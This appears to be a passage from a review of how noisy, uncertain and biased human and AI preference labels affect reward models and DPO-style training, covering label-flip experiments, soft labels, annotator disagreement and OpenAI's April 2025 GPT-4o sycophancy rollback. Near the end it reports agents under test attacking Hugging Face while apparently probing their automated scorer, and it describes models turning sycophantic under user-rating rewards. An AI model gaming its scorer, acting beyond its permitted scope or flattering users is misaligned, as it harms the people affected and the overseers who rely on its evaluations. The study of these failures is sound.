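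Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, report much larger gains with a finer-grained method. They point out that a rejected reply may still contain good passages, and a preferred one may contain mistakes. PORT therefore sets a separate weight for each position in the two replies, counted in tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text. It ranks the probability of every token in the current batch, and at each position it compares the rank of the chosen reply's token with that of the rejected reply's token. If the rejected token ranks higher, the position gets less weight:

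Weight = 1.5 × e^(−0.3 × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

When 40% of the labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were reversed, PORT raised the win rate of Llama-2 7B from 53.4% to 65.9%. The share of replies that another model judged safe rose from 38% to 53%. When the errors fell mainly on close pairs, the win rate rose less, from 53.5% to 62.5%.

These results need independent confirmation. With the values Zhu and colleagues chose, each token's weight always lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT weights every token more heavily than plain DPO does. Some of the gain may come from this overall increase rather than from weighting tokens differently. They also report identical win rates on two different datasets with 30% of labels flipped (56.8% for DPO and 67.6% for PORT), which may be a coincidence or an error in the tables.

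Studies disagree about whether the corrected DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which requires the flip rate, beats plain DPO. Nishimori and colleagues supplied the true rate and still found no advantage in any setting. Fujisawa and colleagues found the corrected loss slightly worse than DPO when 40% of labels were flipped. Zhu and colleagues found that it beat DPO with 30% flipped, by about five points on Llama-2 7B and four on Qwen3-4B.

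The length of training may explain part of this, since a model that sees a wrong label many times has more chance to memorise it. Nishimori and colleagues made only one pass through their language data at the preference stage. In another experiment, they trained a small network from scratch to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits, making a hundred passes through 10,000 pairs. With 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 73.9% for the ordinary loss and 85.6% for the robust sigmoid loss. Zhu and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this explanation. Under random flips, their condition for reweighting to help fails at the start of training and holds only once the model separates most clean pairs well. But the two experiments by Nishimori and colleagues differ in much besides the number of passes, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

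The methods also require different information from the developer. The corrected DPO loss requires the flip rate itself, while symmetric losses require only that the rate be below one half. R3M, Hölder-DPO and PORT do not require a rate, but λ, γ and PORT's two constants partly serve the same purpose, because they determine how readily the method treats a label as unreliable. Choosing them well requires some trustworthy standard. Bukharin and colleagues chose their robot settings by the trained robot's return, and Zhu and colleagues used a separate validation set. Without such a standard, a developer cannot check these choices as easily.

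### Errors that random flips do not imitate

Nearly all the added errors in the language experiments were independent of what the replies said. Symmetric losses can handle an annotator who favours whichever reply comes first, because a developer can shuffle the order, but not one who favours longer replies. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the pair of replies and that their theory does not cover this. If most annotators share a bias, the labels that reflect it agree with each other, and a loss that gives less weight to disagreeing labels will discount the few annotators who don't share it. Deliberately chosen corruption can also do more harm than the same number of random flips.

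Preference datasets contain wrong labels before researchers flip any, so the stated flip rate differs from the actual error rate. Suppose that 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are already wrong. Reversing 40% of all labels at random then makes 45% of them wrong, because a quarter of the reversals correct an existing error. The gap between the shares of correct and wrong labels falls from 50 percentage points to 10, whereas with clean labels it would fall from 100 to 20. A method that seems robust to an increase from 0% to 40% noise may therefore have been tested only on an increase from 25% to 45%. Held-out labels from such a dataset contain the same kinds of error, so an accuracy test can count a model's correct predictions as wrong.

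Using an AI model as judge can also make a shared bias look like an improvement. If the annotators and the judge both favour long, fluent replies, a method that learns this preference more faithfully will get a higher win rate. The robot and digit experiments avoid this problem because the true answer is known, but they involve small networks and simple goals. Because win rates are averages, they can also hide errors on rare subjects such as drunk driving.

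## Experiments in which people say how sure they are

The robust methods in the previous section used hard labels, so they had to infer from the data which labels were unreliable. Annotators could instead say how sure they are. A label of "70% for A" can come from one annotator who feels 70% sure, from seven annotators in ten choosing A, or from an AI model that gives A a probability of 70%. Researchers have tried all three, first with pictures and later with the comparisons that developers use to train language models.

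### The spread of answers across people

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected many people's labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 images into these categories. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. If 45 out of 50 people call a picture a cat and five call it a dog, its soft label is 90% cat and 10% dog.

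Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on these soft labels and, for comparison, on the original single labels. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised the average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures further from the training data, such as a zebra that belongs under "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The average loss, which is high when a classifier gives the correct category a low probability, improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. Classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

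Hard labels worked just as well as soft labels, provided they preserved the disagreement between people instead of replacing their answers with a single label. Peterson and colleagues also trained classifiers on individual answers drawn from the 51 or so for each image. For one network, DenseNet, the loss on held-out human answers was 0.59 with the original labels, 0.32 with soft labels and 0.31 with individual answers. The last two figures are close, which makes sense because the loss on a label of 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" is the average of the losses on nine "cat" labels and one "dog" label.

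Some of the gain may also come from softening labels in almost any way. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels without any human judgement, reduced the same loss to 0.36. When the test used the original single labels, DenseNet did slightly worse with soft labels than without (0.17 compared with 0.14).

### More categories than examples

Demski cites a more striking result, that soft labels can let a system learn more categories than it has examples, which is called "less than one-shot" learning. *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020) compares this to showing an alien zoologist a horse and a rhinoceros and explaining that a unicorn is something in between.

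Their smallest example has two points on a line, three units apart, and three categories. The left point has the label (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the right point has (0, 0.4, 0.6). To classify a new point, the system divides each label by the distance to its point and adds up the results. At a distance d from the left point, the scores are:

Category 1: 0.6/d

Category 2: 0.4/d + 0.4/(3 − d)

Category 3: 0.6/(3 − d)

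Half a unit from the left point, the scores are 1.20, 0.96 and 0.24, so category 1 wins. At the midpoint they are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.40, so category 2 wins, although neither example belongs mainly to it. Each category gets a third of the line. Sucholutsky and Schonlau prove that two points can separate any finite number of categories in this way. A follow-up, *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021), points out that the categories must lie roughly along a line and develops ways to find such lines in real data.

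The trick depends on precise figures. An error of ten percentage points in the teacher's labels could eliminate a category. If the labels were (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), category 2 would score 0.40 at the midpoint, compared with 0.47 for each of the others, and would not win anywhere. Sucholutsky and Schonlau calculated their labels from the result they wanted, which a person giving feedback on an open question cannot do. Their theorem shows how much a soft label could convey, but people may not be able to supply labels that accurate.

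### Asking each annotator for probabilities

Individual annotators could not express doubt in CIFAR-10H. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a frog and 49% sure it shows a deer, they will all answer "frog", and no number of hard labels will show how close the decision was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller therefore asked people for probabilities directly in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022).

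Collins and colleagues chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mainly those that earlier annotators had disagreed about most, and recruited 248 people to label them. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could do the same for the second most likely, and ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show. If someone answered 70% truck and 20% automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that person had not ruled out.

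Classifiers trained on about six of these soft labels per image did as well as classifiers trained on the 51 hard labels per image in CIFAR-10H. The loss on held-out images was 1.28 with soft labels and 1.29 with hard labels, a difference well within the margin of error. The advantage of soft labels was clearer when each image had only one annotator. On images that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, the loss was 12.6 with one soft label per image and 19.2 with one hard label.

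A soft label took a median of 32 seconds to give, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a hard one, so annotators could give roughly 18 hard labels in the time one soft label took. Six soft labels took 192 seconds, about twice as long as 51 hard labels. Collins and colleagues concede that their soft labels have no clear advantage once total annotation time is counted, and recommend them mainly for fields such as medicine, where annotators are scarce.

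A shorter form might work nearly as well. Collins and colleagues estimate that six people could name the most likely category and its probability in 77 seconds in total, and these labels gave a loss of 1.32. Naming the two most likely categories without probabilities would take as long and gave a loss of 1.30. They conclude that probabilities help, but these losses differ by less than their margins of error, so the probabilities may have added very little.

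In the example from the section on stated uncertainty, answers with stated confidence carried about 1.4 times as much information as hard labels. As a rough guide, asking for confidence is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 1.4 times as long, assuming that the developer could use the time saved by collecting hard labels to ask more questions. For labelling tiny pictures, it takes far longer than that. For comparing two long replies, it might well take less, because people spend most of the time reading and one more click adds little.

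Time aside, several hard labels are better than one hedged label when annotators make independent mistakes, because a second person can correct the first, whereas a confidence figure only indicates that the first may be wrong. A hedged label is better when everyone shares the same doubt, as in the frog example, or when only one person's preference matters.

### Whether stated confidence deserves trust

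Stated confidence is itself imperfect feedback. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that people have known biases in judging probabilities, and that one annotator's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. Still, people in their study tended to be unsure about the right images, spreading their probabilities more widely on those that had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators (a correlation of about 0.6). This correlation doesn't show that people were well calibrated, which would require the probabilities themselves to be accurate.

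Collins and colleagues reply that demanding a hard label makes the problem worse, because it forces an annotator to hide all doubt. This argument is persuasive if the learner takes both kinds of label at face value. But a learner can assume an error rate for hard labels, as several earlier methods do, and this may be safer than taking an overconfident person's stated confidence at face value.

They also asked people to consider how 100 other workers might answer, because earlier research had found that this makes responses more representative. However, it also changes what the reported percentage means. Someone who is sure that a picture shows a frog but expects 30 people in 100 to say "deer" may now answer 70%, which is a forecast of disagreement rather than a measure of personal doubt. A learner should treat the two differently, as the earlier comparison of Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence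 showed.

Another approach is to infer people's uncertainty without asking about it. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that trainers often praise an action that is merely close to the best one:

P(praise) = μ × e^(−(a − λ)²/(2σ²))

Here a is the action, λ is the action the trainer likes best, μ is the chance that the trainer praises λ, and σ describes how far an action can be from λ and still get praise. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer praises an action one step from λ 55% of the time, and an action three steps away 1% of the time. The trainer is more likely to criticize actions further from λ, and may also stay silent. The learner estimates λ and σ from the trainer's past responses.

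He and colleagues had 40 students teach a system how bright they liked a lamp to be while reading, watching videos and talking. There were ten levels to choose from:

| How the system found the level | Average steps per activity |
|---|---|
| Model of unsure trainers | 6.0 |
| Students set the lamp themselves | 7.9 |
| Model in which trainers praise only the best level, with 10% errors | 8.2 |
| Standard trial-and-error method | 14.7 |

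The students were slower when they set the lamp themselves because they often jumped from too bright to much too dark. The model of unsure trainers also did best in a second experiment, in which 40 people taught a virtual dog to catch rats. Both tasks suit the model unusually well because brightness and position, unlike replies to a medical question, have natural scales on which one action can be close to another. The model also assumes that errors reflect vagueness around a correct preference, so if a trainer consistently praises the wrong level, the learner will settle on it.

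### Graded answers, ties and "cannot judge"

People who compare replies from language models usually grade their preference with phrases such as "slightly better" or "much better". These grades describe the size of a preference, not how sure someone is of it, but they also seem related to how reliable the answer is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people used a five-point scale to compare replies from assistants that can draw on stored information about the user. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

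If people had fixed preferences and each answer had an independent 20% chance of being reversed, the expected agreement rate would be 68%. But the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and some people may have changed their minds. Repeating the questions also cannot reveal mistakes that people make both times.

Some forms let annotators decline to choose. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check of model outputs in which annotators could answer "A", "B", "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". For a reward model, a tie means the two scores should be about equal, which a soft label of 50% expresses. "Cannot judge" gives no information about the replies, so it should leave the scores unchanged, as virtual evidence of 50% would. "Both bad" means both scores should be low, which a comparison cannot express. Putting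 "both bad" and "cannot judge" in one option does little harm in a check of outputs, but it would lose information in training.

### Stated strength compared with agreement

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals of a strong preference on one dataset, MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of replies and marked their preference as slight or clear. Its method partly answers the objection about calibration because it uses only the order of these signals. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, within a single annotator's answers if necessary. An annotator who says "clear" too readily then does little harm, as long as their "clear" preferences are still stronger than their "slight" ones.

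Suppose an annotator marks one preference as clear and another as slight, and the reward model gives the chosen replies leads of h₁ and h₂. The method maximises the probability of this ranking:

P(ranking) = e^h₁/(e^h₁ + e^h₂ + 1) × e^h₂/(e^h₂ + 1)

If the clear preference has a lead of 2 and the slight one a lead of 1, the probability is 0.49. If the leads are swapped, it is 0.22. The Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which preference was stronger. With a single comparison, the new formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

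Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models in 30 runs and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed gave a score 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, and the method could match that model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by each annotator's stated strength of preference added 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The time people took to answer did not help, possibly because they also had to answer other questions about each pair.

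This is some evidence that a developer gains more from extra annotators than from more detailed answers. But the comparison was uneven. Agreement was based on four people's judgements of each pair, and each of them had to read both replies. The stated strength came from one person. It had only two levels, and the method could learn nothing from it when every comparison in a group had the same level, so a finer scale might do better.

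Annotators may also agree because they share a bias. If that bias is towards long answers, they will agree most strongly where it is strongest, and the method will train the reward model to put the widest gaps between rewards there.

### Probabilities from AI models

An AI judge can supply a probability with every label at almost no extra cost. Furuta and colleagues worked out a way of using such probabilities in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, which of two replies was better, and took the probabilities it gave to the answers "(1)" and "(2)". They did this with the replies in both orders and averaged the results. Their training method, GDPO, scales the lead h of the preferred reply according to the judge's probability p:

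Loss on one record = −log σ((2p − 1)h)

The record has no effect at p = 0.5, and the method is ordinary DPO at p = 1. The table shows how strongly a 70% label pulls the model towards the preferred reply. A negative number means the label pulls the model away from that reply.

| Lead of the preferred reply | DPO (hard label) | Ordinary soft label | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
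| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

An ordinary soft label trains the model towards a 70% preference for the favoured answer, whereas GDPO uses the 70% only to set how strongly the model is trained to prefer that answer. Furuta and colleagues compared DPO, ordinary soft labels and GDPO on plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. Against plans written by GPT-4, their win rates were 66%, 36% and 72% respectively. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the win rates were closer together, at 16%, 16% and 20%.

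The models trained on ordinary soft labels produced the worst plans, even though they were the best at predicting the judge's preferences. To see how this can happen, suppose a model starts out giving a mediocre reply a probability of 80% and a better one 20%. If β is 1, fitting a 70% label exactly multiplies the odds of the better reply by 7/3, which raises its probability to 37%. A model that always produces its likeliest reply will still produce the mediocre one. Methods that exaggerate the gap between the two replies can overcome this, but they do so by discarding the doubt recorded in the label.

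The results should be read with some caution because PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the winners. In most pairs from the usual datasets, PaLM 2-L also gave one reply a probability above 95% of being better, so soft labels differed little from hard ones. Furuta and colleagues therefore had to create pairs of more evenly matched replies. They left tests with real human votes to later work.

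A model's confidence can also decide which labels to keep. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model with 125 million parameters labelled comparisons for the training of a model ten times its size. The larger model's score, averaged over three versions of HH-RLHF, depended on which labels it received:

| Labels used for training | Gold reward accuracy |
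|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% |
| All of the small model's labels | 66.7% |
| Its most confident 75% | 67.3% |
| Its most confident 50% | 67.8% |
| Its most confident 30% | 70.0% |

The benefit seems to come mostly from leaving out difficult comparisons. That may be worthwhile on average, but a small model is likely to be least confident about unusual questions, where there are few other labels to learn from. The advantage over human labels also depends on the reliability of the gold standard used for scoring.

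Developers can train an AI judge to report better probabilities, much as they might hope to recalibrate people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes training judges with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a judge by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people prefer option A and 0 if they prefer option B. The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches how often people prefer A. If they prefer A 70% of the time, a judge that says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

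This requires many labels for each kind of comparison, and most datasets have too few human labels to estimate a probability reliably. The researchers therefore generated about 110,000 labels with another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that learns from these labels learns how often Gemini would prefer A. That matches how often people would prefer A only if Gemini's answers vary in the same way as theirs.

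## Observations of real feedback and of deployed systems

People who compare the same two replies often choose differently, even when no researcher has tampered with the labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects such as OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They had selected crowdworkers mainly for their sophisticated conversations with the AI, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and had not screened them for label quality.

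Stricter screening does not remove the disagreement. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, researchers tested 50 people on ten easy comparisons, required at least nine correct answers, and hired 16. The average agreement between one annotator and the others still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the kind of task.

These figures do not translate directly into error rates. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and two judges each miss it independently with probability ρ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

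Agreement = (1 − ρ)² + ρ²

An agreement rate of 63% then means that each judge is wrong about 25% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. But if opinion on each pair divides about 75 to 25, two people picked at random will also agree about 63% of the time without either making a mistake.

### Auditing labels without an answer key

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) used further human judgement to find wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They had annotators re-read part of the dataset and counted a label as a mistake if the annotators could argue that the rejected reply was better. In their example, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The original annotator preferred an offer to design a board game to a reply suggesting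 other activities. Yeh and colleagues consider this a clear mistake because they take the user to be asking for other activities. But "others" could also mean other board games, so even this example depends on how one reads the question.

Song and colleagues relied on AI models instead. Gemini faulted 15% of randomly drawn training records and 18.4% of a random sample from the test set. The researchers showed Gemini each record next to the similar record that contradicted it most, which may have made it more likely to find fault. The count also depends heavily on how many models must agree. Among the 450 suspicious test pairs, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three AI models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Song and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how strict each model was about calling a label wrong.

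They also checked whether correcting the labels helped. They reversed 2,890 training labels, deleted 974 pairs in which both records were faulty, and trained a model from scratch. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. Deleting every suspicious pair without using an AI judge gave 68.8%. The rise to 69.0% is weak evidence that the corrections were right, because each version of the data had one training run.

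*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a much higher estimate for HH-RLHF, 39%. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Cleanlab also flagged 48% of SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback. The form of the data may explain part of this gap. The researchers counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have treated each reply as a separate record, labeled "good" if the annotator had chosen it. A bad reply that beat a worse one would then be labeled "good", and Cleanlab could flag it even though the annotator had chosen correctly. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback avoid this problem because they score replies individually.

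Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from 15% to 39%, including about 25% from Hölder-DPO. Each method defines a wrong label differently, so the range does not give bounds on a single true value.

Another approach is to compare a person's ratings of the same or equivalent items. *PRISM*, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100, includes some identical exchanges that the same person scored more than once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the same person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. If that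 person had a settled opinion, at least one of the ratings misstates it. This method works without an outside standard for correct ratings, but it misses mistakes that people make consistently.

When people judge simulated robots, the reward computed by the simulator gives researchers an imperfect standard for checking the labels. In two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that the labels contradicted this reward 60% and 55% of the time. Methods that assume an error rate below one half would learn the reverse of the programmed goal from such data. However, the people may have been judging something that the reward did not measure, so calling their labels wrong assumes that the reward states the goal correctly.

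### Sincere labels that disagree

If people disagree because they want different things, correcting the minority's labels would remove accurate information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several judgements of each pair. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different replies, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. That covered 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded what might have divided the annotators:

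| Possible reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the replies | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. Their evidence supports this for the pairs they read, though they inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators. They also looked only at pairs that annotators disagreed on, so their method could not find mistakes that all the annotators made.

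Yeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about HH-RLHF. Among records on which their annotators disagreed, they attributed 28% to subjective questions, 29% to people valuing different qualities, and 37% to people setting different thresholds for the same quality. In another group of records, annotators agreed that both replies were bad, but the original form had no option for this.

The wording of the task also affects how often annotators agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall judgement agreed 61.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. Presumably, some people had been giving more weight to helpfulness and others to safety. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic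 variation, which a model could learn.

A standard reward model cannot represent this variation because it gives each reply a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority labels from MultiPref. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the higher-scoring reply an average 79% chance of winning. When most annotators called the pair a tie, it still gave one reply a 66% chance. When annotators disagreed on the winner, the model's predictions were about as decisive as when they agreed.

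*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgements but that the reward model never receives. Hidden context can mislead a learner even if every label is sincere. Suppose, for example, that people ask an assistant how much of a medicine to give. Six in ten are asking for an adult and four in ten for a small child, but they don't say which. The assistant can state the adult dose (reply A) or ask who the medicine is for (reply B). For an adult, A is 1 point better than B because it saves a step. For a child, A is 10 points worse because the dose is dangerous.

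If everyone chooses the reply that is better in their situation, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and an assistant that maximises this reward will give everyone the adult dose. The average value of A compared with B is actually:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points

Collecting more labels would only confirm the lead of 0.41. Each label is true of the person who gave it but is corrupt evidence about what is good for users in general.

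The result can also depend on which other replies are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds reply C, which refuses to discuss doses. People asking for an adult rank the replies A, B, C, while parents rank them B, C, A because a refusal is safer than a dangerous dose. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their total wins. B gains many wins by always beating C, so the model now puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, though 60% of people still choose A over B. The developer gets a safer assistant only because the dataset happened to include a refusal.

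Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible values for each reply instead of one score. A wide range is a sign that people's situations or aims may differ, and developers can then favour replies that few people would find very bad. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models of this kind. They measured how well the models recognise contested pairs by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. This chance was 16 percentage points higher for the new models than for standard ones. But from the labels on A and B, a developer can learn only that 40% of people prefer B, not that the wrong dose could harm a child. To learn that, the developer would need to know who was asking or how much was at stake.

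### Errors that recur in the same direction

Annotators' preferences about the length of replies reflect both taste and bias, which comparisons alone cannot separate. Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that annotators favour longer replies overall, but find that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then studied how people judged them. Assertive wording skewed how many factual errors people perceived. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. If so, training strengthens a quality that makes the models' mistakes harder for annotators to judge.

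Agreement with the user can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written reply that supports their mistaken view to a correct one, and that reward models do the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Some conversations could disempower people in ways they would later regret, and users gave these a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. In a separate test with artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. The researchers think this may reflect a weakness in short-term ratings, but acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant. The ratings record what users liked at the time, so they don't show whether users would approve later.

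Inconsistent annotators may skew feedback in one direction. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-average inconsistency rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. The paper argues that inconsistent answers therefore do not cancel out as random noise would. However, some annotators may be consistent partly because their ratings are near an end of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent people could favour severe raters whether or not they are right.

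Majority votes work well when annotators make mistakes on different comparisons. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on every pair, with independent errors. Now suppose instead that they share a bias toward length. On 80% of pairs each annotator is right 80% of the time, but on the other 20% the worse reply is longer and each is right only 30% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but voting no longer helps much:

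| Annotators per pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared length bias | Majority right when the worse reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 16% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | under 0.1% |

With more annotators, the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong on the pairs where the bias leads most annotators to the wrong answer. The Dawid-Skene method and the majority vote that identifies corrupt states have the same weakness.

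A correction for random flips can make matters worse. The developer in this example might correctly estimate that 30% of all labels are wrong. On the biased pairs, 70% of labels favour the longer, worse reply. If these labels contained random flips at a rate of 30%, the share of clean labels in favour of that reply would be:

(0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 100%

The correction turns a 70% majority for the worse reply into unanimous support. It uses the right average error rate but assumes that the rate is the same for every pair.

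### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, or urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such models with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour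 agreeable replies.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each signal, but an example shows how adding a signal can reverse a preference. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Raising their weight to 40%, with both signals unchanged, puts the honest reply 0.2 points behind.

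Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

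The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. Users who reward flattery during training are likely to reward it in a test too, so the favourable test results did not independently confirm the favourable training results. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence, but they had only an impression that conflicted with the measurements.

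By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

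AI agents can also target feedback that comes from software. When agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their automated scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Incidents like these show that problems with feedback occur outside controlled experiments, but not how often, because companies may not notice or report milder cases. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI restored the whole previous version, and its account describes no test that removed only the user ratings. People outside the company therefore cannot tell whether removing the ratings, giving them less weight or measuring sycophancy before release would have been enough.
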